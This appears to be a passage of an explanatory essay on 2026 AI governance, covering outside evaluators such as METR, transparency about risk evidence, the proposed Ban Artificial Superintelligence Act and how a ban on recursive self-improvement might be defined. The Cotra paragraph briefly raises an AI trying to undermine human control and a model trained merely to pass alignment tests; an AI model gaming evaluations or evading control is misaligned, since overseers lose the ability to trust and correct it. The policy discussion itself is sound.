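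Outside evaluators could make such promises more credible. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's October review is some evidence of independence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR published its criticisms without redactions. Even so, Anthropic could end the arrangement if METR's criticism began to hurt the company, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

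Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass it, so evaluators have few clear claims to verify. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning after the recent incidents. Companies can evidently slow down voluntarily, but only for as long as each thinks it can sustain doing so.

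A law could bind every company in a country, so none would have to trust its domestic rivals. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. The bill would not bind developers abroad, so American companies might stop while others continued, unless other countries agreed to similar rules.

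Weaker laws have critics too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted would be better than no federal law, because it would override so many state laws.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend almost entirely on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. Ord's inclusive definition would cover programmers who already use AI to write code for the next model, while under Anthropic's strict one the ban would take effect only when an AI could already build its successor alone. A useful law would need to draw the line somewhere between the two, for example by requiring people to approve each new training run. It would also need inspectors who could tell whether those people had understood what they were approving.
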